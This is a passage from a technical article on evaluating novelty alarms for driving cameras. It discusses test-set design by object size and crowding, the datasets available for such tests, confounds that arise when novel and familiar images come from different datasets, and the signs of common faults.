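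### A test set that shows both costs

A test should report detection rates by object size and false-alarm rates by how crowded the frame is, because a single average can hide a failure at some sizes or levels of crowding. Each test frame with a novel object should contain only one. If a frame contained three and the alarm detected each independently with a probability of 50%, it would go off in 87.5% of such frames, which would overstate how well it detects a single object.

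Suitable size groups are 100 to 400 pixels, 400 to 1,600, 1,600 to 6,400, and larger. With the camera from the earlier examples, an obstacle one metre wide and high covers 100, 400, 1,600 and 6,400 pixels at 200, 100, 50 and 25 metres. The familiar frames could be grouped into those with up to 5 boxes, 6 to 20, and more than 20. Placing novel objects of every size in quiet and crowded scenes would show whether traffic hides them.

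An alarm in a novel frame should count as a detection only if the highest score lies on the novel object. Otherwise, at a threshold that flags 33% of familiar crowded frames, about a third of novel crowded frames would count as detections even if the score did not respond to the object. This check works for the maximum and the patch maximum, but not for the mean, which gives no location.

Detection rates measured on small groups of objects are uncertain. With 50 objects in a group and a true detection rate of 50%, the measured rate has a standard deviation of 7 points. Adding more frames of the same objects barely reduces this uncertainty. For example, the Lost and Found test set has 1,068 annotated frames from 61 sequences. At a detection rate of 80%, treating every frame as independent gives a standard deviation of 1.2 points, but treating only the sequences as independent gives about 5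 points.

Chan and colleagues divided their 388 road obstacles by size into eight equal groups and counted the obstacles with no detected pixels. Every method tended to miss more of the smaller ones. In the box test by Lee and colleagues, which used MS-COCO photographs as the novel images, the AUROC on PASCAL-VOC fell from 94.2% for the second-largest boxes away from the border to 84.8% for the smallest. The corresponding figures on BDD100K were 96.8% and 95.9%, so detection is not always much worse for small boxes.

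The test should separate unknown objects from changed surroundings. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses separate test sets for novel objects, changed environments and both together. If an alarm detects only the combination, it may be responding mostly to the weather or the city.

### Object sizes and familiar frames in existing datasets

Camera datasets with novel objects are mostly used to test pixel scores, so many lack matching frames that contain only familiar objects. The next table gives the average object size that Chan and colleagues measured, as a share of the image.

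| Dataset | Images in the novel part | Average object size | Familiar frames from a matching source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found, test part | 1,203 | 0.08% | Cityscapes, with the same recording setup |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found, validation | 100 | 0.13% | Cityscapes, with the same recording setup |
| RoadObstacle21 | 327 | 0.10% | no separate set |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 100 | 4.12% | none, since every image has an anomaly |
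| BDD-Anomaly | 810 | 0.55% | BDD100K |

RoadObstacle21 and RoadAnomaly21 are the two datasets of SegmentMeIfYouCan. An object covering 0.08% of a Cityscapes-sized frame has about 1,700 pixels, close to the size of the one-metre obstacle at 50 metres. An average RoadAnomaly21 object would have about 86,000 pixels in the same frame, roughly four times as many as a top-1% pool holds. Top-1% pooling could therefore do well on RoadAnomaly21 and still miss debris on a road.

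Obstacle sizes also vary widely around the averages. RoadObstacle21 has obstacles from 18 to 77,435 pixels, which makes it a good source for the size groups. However, its labels cover only the road and exclude everything else, so it is of little use for measuring false alarms from parked cars or buildings. Chan and colleagues note that cracks, leaves, gravel and wet surfaces on the road can also trigger false alarms.

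Lost and Found has many small objects, but some of its frames are nearly identical, and its obstacles include children and bicycles, which networks trained on Cityscapes have already learned to recognize. Chan's group removed the images with children and bicycles for its own tests, leaving 1,043. *OoDIS* (2024) adds a separate label for each object in RoadAnomaly21, RoadObstacle21 and Fishyscapes Lost & Found, so a tester can select frames with one novel object.

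Fishyscapes Static offers closer pairs, showing the same street with and without an object. Di Biase and colleagues describe it as blending objects from PASCAL-VOC into Cityscapes validation images. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) lists 30 public images and 1,000 hidden ones. The difference in score between the two versions of a street measures the effect of the pasted object, including any traces of the pasting. ACDC-POC, which *Generalize or Detect?* (2024) uses, has 200 images of bad weather and night scenes with generated objects. Comparing them with the original images would show whether an alarm still detects an object when the whole scene has changed.

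BDD-Anomaly's novel and familiar images both come from BDD100K, but the novel objects are motorcycles, bicycles and trains, so the designer has to train a network without these classes. Chan and colleagues also found labelling mistakes in the dataset. *Open-World Panoptic Segmentation* (2024) presents PANIC, a more varied set of 800 images with 58 unknown categories, including forklifts and electric scooters. The known classes are those of Cityscapes.

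DriveOSS comes closest to the test an alarm needs. One vehicle recorded 19 familiar drives (4,624 frames) and 33 drives with unknown objects, such as ladders and shopping carts (8,037 frames). Both parts include clear, cloudy, rainy, snowy and night scenes. DriveOSS labels LiDAR points rather than pixels, but a tester could project the points into the camera images to estimate object sizes.

The familiar and novel drives follow routes that do not overlap. Yan and colleagues chose this to stop networks from using location-specific backgrounds, but it means a frame score could separate familiar from novel drives by responding to differences between the routes, without detecting any object. Any frames from the novel drives with no unknown object in view would be better familiar examples, because they show the same streets as the frames with unknown objects.

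### Novel and familiar images from different datasets

If all novel images come from one dataset and all familiar images from another, an alarm can score well just by distinguishing the datasets. Differences in camera, image compression, weather and composition then count as evidence of novelty.

Suppose the novel object raises a normally distributed frame score by 0.5 standard deviations and the change of dataset raises it by 2. The object alone would give an AUROC of 64%, the change of dataset alone would give 92%, and the two together would give 96%. On the road, the AUROC would be 64%, because frames with and without novel objects come from the same camera.

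Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *FindMeIfYouCan*, examined the benchmark that Lee's group also used, which takes its novel photographs from MS-COCO and OpenImages. They found people and other familiar objects in these photographs. The benchmark counts every box in them as novel, so giving an ordinary person a high novelty score improves a method's AUROC, even if the method is wrongly responding to the photographic style.

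The benchmark also leaves out objects that never receive a box. A detector trained on BDD100K drew no box in 59% of the OpenImages photographs and 45% of the MS-COCO ones, and the AUROC excludes those images. If a frame alarm based on boxes caught 95% of the remaining OpenImages photographs, it would detect only 39% of the full set.

Montoya's group removed the familiar objects and sorted the novel images by their similarity to the training data. On average, the methods identified about 14% of the unknown objects most similar to PASCAL-VOC classes. For the BDD100K detectors, which were tested on the least similar images, scores based on class outputs identified about 3% of unknown objects, and scores based on internal features identified about 9%. AUROC differed little between similar and dissimilar objects. The low identification rates depend on the detectors' confidence thresholds.

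The cleaned benchmark still takes its novel and familiar images from different datasets, and Montoya and colleagues do not measure how much this affects the results. Lee and colleagues cite evidence that the effect can be large. VOS, the method introduced with the benchmark, which retrains a detector with artificial outliers, loses most of its advantage when familiar and novel objects both come from MS-COCO.

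A designer can extend PLUM's background-box check to whole frames by comparing object-free frames from both sources. If the AUROC between the two sets is far from 50%, the result on novel frames needs retesting with matching images.

### Faults and their signs

Recording the drive, the number of boxes, the object size and the position of the highest score for every alarm makes most faults visible. These faults can be severe. In the obstacle test by Chan and colleagues, the density score fitted to Cityscapes features produced 10,972 false regions in 327 images, about 34 per image. They attribute the poor results of such scores to unfamiliar road surfaces.

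| Sign in the test | Likely fault | First change to try |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms rise with the number of objects | One threshold for a maximum or a sum | Set thresholds by object count |
| The highest scores lie along the edges of familiar objects | Thin bands of uncertain pixels dominate the pool | Use a patch maximum, then retest the smallest objects |
| Detection falls sharply with object size | The pool or window is larger than the object, or the detector draws no box | Reduce the pool or window, and add a pixel-based alarm |
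| Alarms follow the camera or city, even without novel objects | The score responds to the source of the image | Recalibrate on local drives and test with matching images |
| The highest score stays at one image position | The bonnet or dirt on the lens dominates the maximum | Mask the bonnet or clean the lens |
| The false-alarm rate is correct on random frames but too high on other drives | Calibration and test frames come from the same drives | Split the data by drive and add more drives |
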